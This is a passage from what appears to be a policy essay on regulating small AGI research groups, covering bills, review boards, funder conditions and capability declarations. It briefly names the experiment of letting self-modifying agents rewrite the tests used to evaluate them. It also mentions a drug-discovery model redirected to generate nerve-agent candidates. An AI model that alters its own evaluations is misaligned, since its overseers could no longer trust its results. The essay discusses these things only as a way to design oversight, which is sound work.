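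| Can modify its own functions | The Darwin Gödel Machine, Goertzel's OmegaClaw agents and perhaps Soar |

None of these examples needs a frontier training run of its own. The poker program Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2019, used about $150 worth of cloud computing to learn to bluff well enough to beat professionals. A court might decide that bluffing in a game isn't the sort of deception that could lead to superintelligence, but a small company's founder would need a lawyer's advice on the question.

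*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a more serious example, involving weapons. The four researchers, two of them at a small American drug-discovery company, normally told their software to avoid toxic molecules, but for this experiment they told it to seek them. Within six hours, on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them. A rule for AGI groups would not have covered this software, which was nowhere near general intelligence, but a rule based on capabilities might have.

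Evolutionary projects are the most likely to be covered, because they work entirely by changing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a slightly misleading example of low compute, since much of its ability came from language models that took far more compute to train. A MOSES-style search needs no language model, but it evolves separate programs and does not have to change itself. Monty would have none of the five traits on an ordinary reading. If storing a new model of a mug counted as modifying its functions, almost all machine learning would have to be counted the same way.

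According to Reason, the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, where a person knows of a serious risk and ignores it. Ecoffet and colleagues explained why designers can't predict what an open-ended search will produce, and a team that had read their warning would find it harder to claim it didn't know of the risk.

The ban on funding might affect small groups more than the threat of prison. A foundation without technical staff couldn't easily tell whether a robotics project had one of the traits, and would probably refuse to fund any project described as AGI. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Those rules would require firms to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The Thousand Brains Project changes its public code many times a month, and it is unclear whether each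 update would count as a deployment.

Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. Reason objects that it would still outlaw models already in use, because its sponsors have said that today's AI can hack into computers and automate research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the reliance on language models, wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country.

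The Sanders-Casar bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would prohibit AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place. A narrower law would probably not cover Monty, but it would still need a definition precise enough to determine whether it covers systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

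### Amodei's plan for frontier laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a much narrower law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

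This plan would place no new duties on a ten-person group developing an unusual cognitive architecture. That is sensible if large companies reach dangerous capabilities first, as Amodei and most people in the field expect. If Byrnes is right, the plan would slow down the companies best able to test a new system without restricting the small groups he worries about. It could still help if AI agents at a frontier company discovered the new method, because on-site evaluators would have a good chance of hearing about it early.

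### Review boards, funders and declarations

Several lighter measures could reach small groups without threatening anyone with prison. The costs below are rough guesses for an ordinary year.

| Measure | Who would act | Trigger | Cost to a team of ten | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research review board | A university or a board shared by several groups | A new project | A written proposal and a few weeks' wait | Call the work narrow AI |
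| Review modelled on biology | The group's institution, under a government funder's rules | An experiment on an agreed list | Staff training and a safety plan for each listed experiment | Do the work outside a funded institution |
| Funder's conditions | A foundation, government agency or investor | A grant or its renewal | A few days of testing and writing | Take money from someone else |
| Declaration based on capability | The group, reporting to a public office | A test result | Regular tests and a short form | Don't run the tests |

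In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards modelled on those that approve medical experiments on people. Experts would decide whether a project could lead to AGI. If so, it could face anything from supervision or funding limits to a complete ban. The boards would also encourage safety research.

The board could easily identify projects whose websites say they aim at AGI. It would have more trouble deciding which of them deserve attention this year, since nearly all are far from succeeding. Favouring safety research also creates a loophole if, as Byrnes warns, most of the dangerous work is done under safety labels. The board would have to ask what else a project's method could do, regardless of its stated purpose.

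Biology has a more precise trigger for review. The US government's 2014 policy on dual-use research (research that people could also use to cause harm) listed 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a disease spread more easily. A researcher working with a listed agent had to tell the institution's review committee, which decided whether the work was risky enough to need a formal plan. An institution that ignored the policy could lose federal funding. The government has since revised the rules, but the basic design would suit AI fairly well.

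An AI version could list experiments rather than projects. Good candidates would be letting agents rewrite the tests used to evaluate them (which *Hyperagents* suggests for future work), giving a self-modifying agent open access to the internet, and running a new learning rule with 100 times more compute than before. Most weeks, a small team would have nothing to report. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the dangerous experiment before a researcher does it. Biologists had decades of experience with the 15 listed agents, while nobody has yet seen a dangerous brain-like AI.

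A small group could also struggle to staff the committee itself. The 2014 policy called for at least five members, which would be half the staff of a ten-person group, and anyone involved in the project had to step aside. But the policy allowed institutions to use an outside committee, and several AI groups could share one. A larger problem was that the policy exempted private companies that received no federal money for life sciences. A similar exemption in AI would leave out many of the companies for which GCRI found no sign of safety work.

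Funders could fill some of this gap. The Gates Foundation pays part of the Thousand Brains Project's costs, and American military research offices have supported Soar for decades. These funders could ask for a two-page annual report on what the team tested, what would make it test again and who outside the group had read the results. A sponsor that pays a large share of a small group's budget has far more influence over it than a regulator that doesn't know the group exists. The reporting condition would also apply to groups the sponsor funds in other countries.

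Funders' influence can also make testing and reporting worse, because a team that might lose its grant over a worrying result has a reason to test less rigorously or write vaguely. A funder could reduce that temptation by promising to keep paying salaries while the group investigated. Investors have less reason to ask for tests, because they are hoping for a dramatic jump in ability. Groups that live on savings or token sales can ignore funders.

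Declarations based on a system's capabilities could cover small groups. The EU can already designate a small general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, but its officials first have to know that the model exists. A public office could ask any developer, whatever its size or method, to notify it when a system passes one of a few agreed tests. One test might be whether the system can, without help from a frontier model, complete a computer task that takes a skilled person eight hours. Another might be whether a tenfold increase in compute greatly improves the system's performance on several unrelated tasks.

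The second test would suit alternative paths particularly well, because it could identify a method that improves with scale while the system is still weak. It would also produce many false alarms, because plenty of methods improve quickly from a low starting point and then stop. The office should therefore treat a declaration as a reason to talk and attach no penalty to it.

A group can avoid the whole scheme by not testing. A voluntary system could only use persuasion to prevent this, while a compulsory one would need to require a test every six months or after each major change. The office would also have to protect what it received. A register of promising unconventional methods would be a very attractive target for thieves, so groups should report their results and contact details but withhold the algorithm.

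### Freedom of research and vague definitions

Restrictions on research conflict with scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues don't deny it. They argue that the ban would be narrow, that useful applications could continue, and that governments already restrict nuclear research. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI.

That hope is reasonable for research on larger language models but less so for brain-like AI, where the relevant discoveries may come from ordinary neuroscience. An epilepsy laboratory that studies how the cortex learns could find part of the algorithm that Byrnes fears. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also stop medical research, unless it exempted neuroscience and so missed the most important source of ideas.

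Nuclear secrecy is also a mixed precedent. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Governments could still guard the uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb, whereas someone who read about a learning algorithm that needs little compute would need only a computer to use it.

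Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and transparency to prevent abuse. Their argument is much stronger for the leading laboratories than for a hobbyist whose work will almost certainly fail, and governments would have to interview many hobbyists to find the rare one who might succeed.

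Vague definitions make these problems worse, because cautious researchers may abandon harmless work and reckless ones may decide that the rule doesn't apply to them. A list like the one in biology makes clear what the rule covers but misses anything new. Broad wording such as "could lead to superintelligence" misses very little but gives researchers almost no guidance. One compromise is to reserve prison for a short list of clearly described acts and use the broader wording only to decide who must talk to a reviewer. A mistake about a borderline case would then take up only an afternoon of a group's time.

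### Moving abroad and favouring large companies

Small groups can relocate more easily than data centres. The Thousand Brains Project's staff already work remotely, and GCRI found AGI projects in 37 countries. Barnett warns that researchers might move to states that refuse to cooperate with monitoring. For frontier AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They therefore want a global agreement backed by sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures.

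A national ban might still do some good. People have families and mortgages, and most won't emigrate to avoid a form or a two-week review. More would leave if they faced 20 years in prison, and those most likely to go would include the researchers most convinced that they were close to succeeding. Light rules would therefore drive fewer researchers abroad than harsh ones, but they would also prevent less of the research.

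One worry is that rules protect large companies, because compliance takes up a larger share of a small group's time. If compliance took one person three months a year, it would use 2.5% of the working time of a ten-person group and 0.005% of that of a company with 5,000 staff. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But the plan puts its burden on the frontier laboratories themselves, so the objection is stronger against rules that apply to everyone.

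MIRI's agreement would hurt the large companies by stopping their biggest training runs, but it could also protect their existing products. They could keep selling access to models trained before the ban, while no newcomer could train a competitor above 10²⁴ FLOP. A whitelist of approved methods would also favour the methods these companies already use. Scher and colleagues would accept much larger economic costs than that to prevent extinction. A coalition could still reduce the companies' advantage by letting small groups apply to add new methods to the whitelist, with public money paying for the safety reviews.
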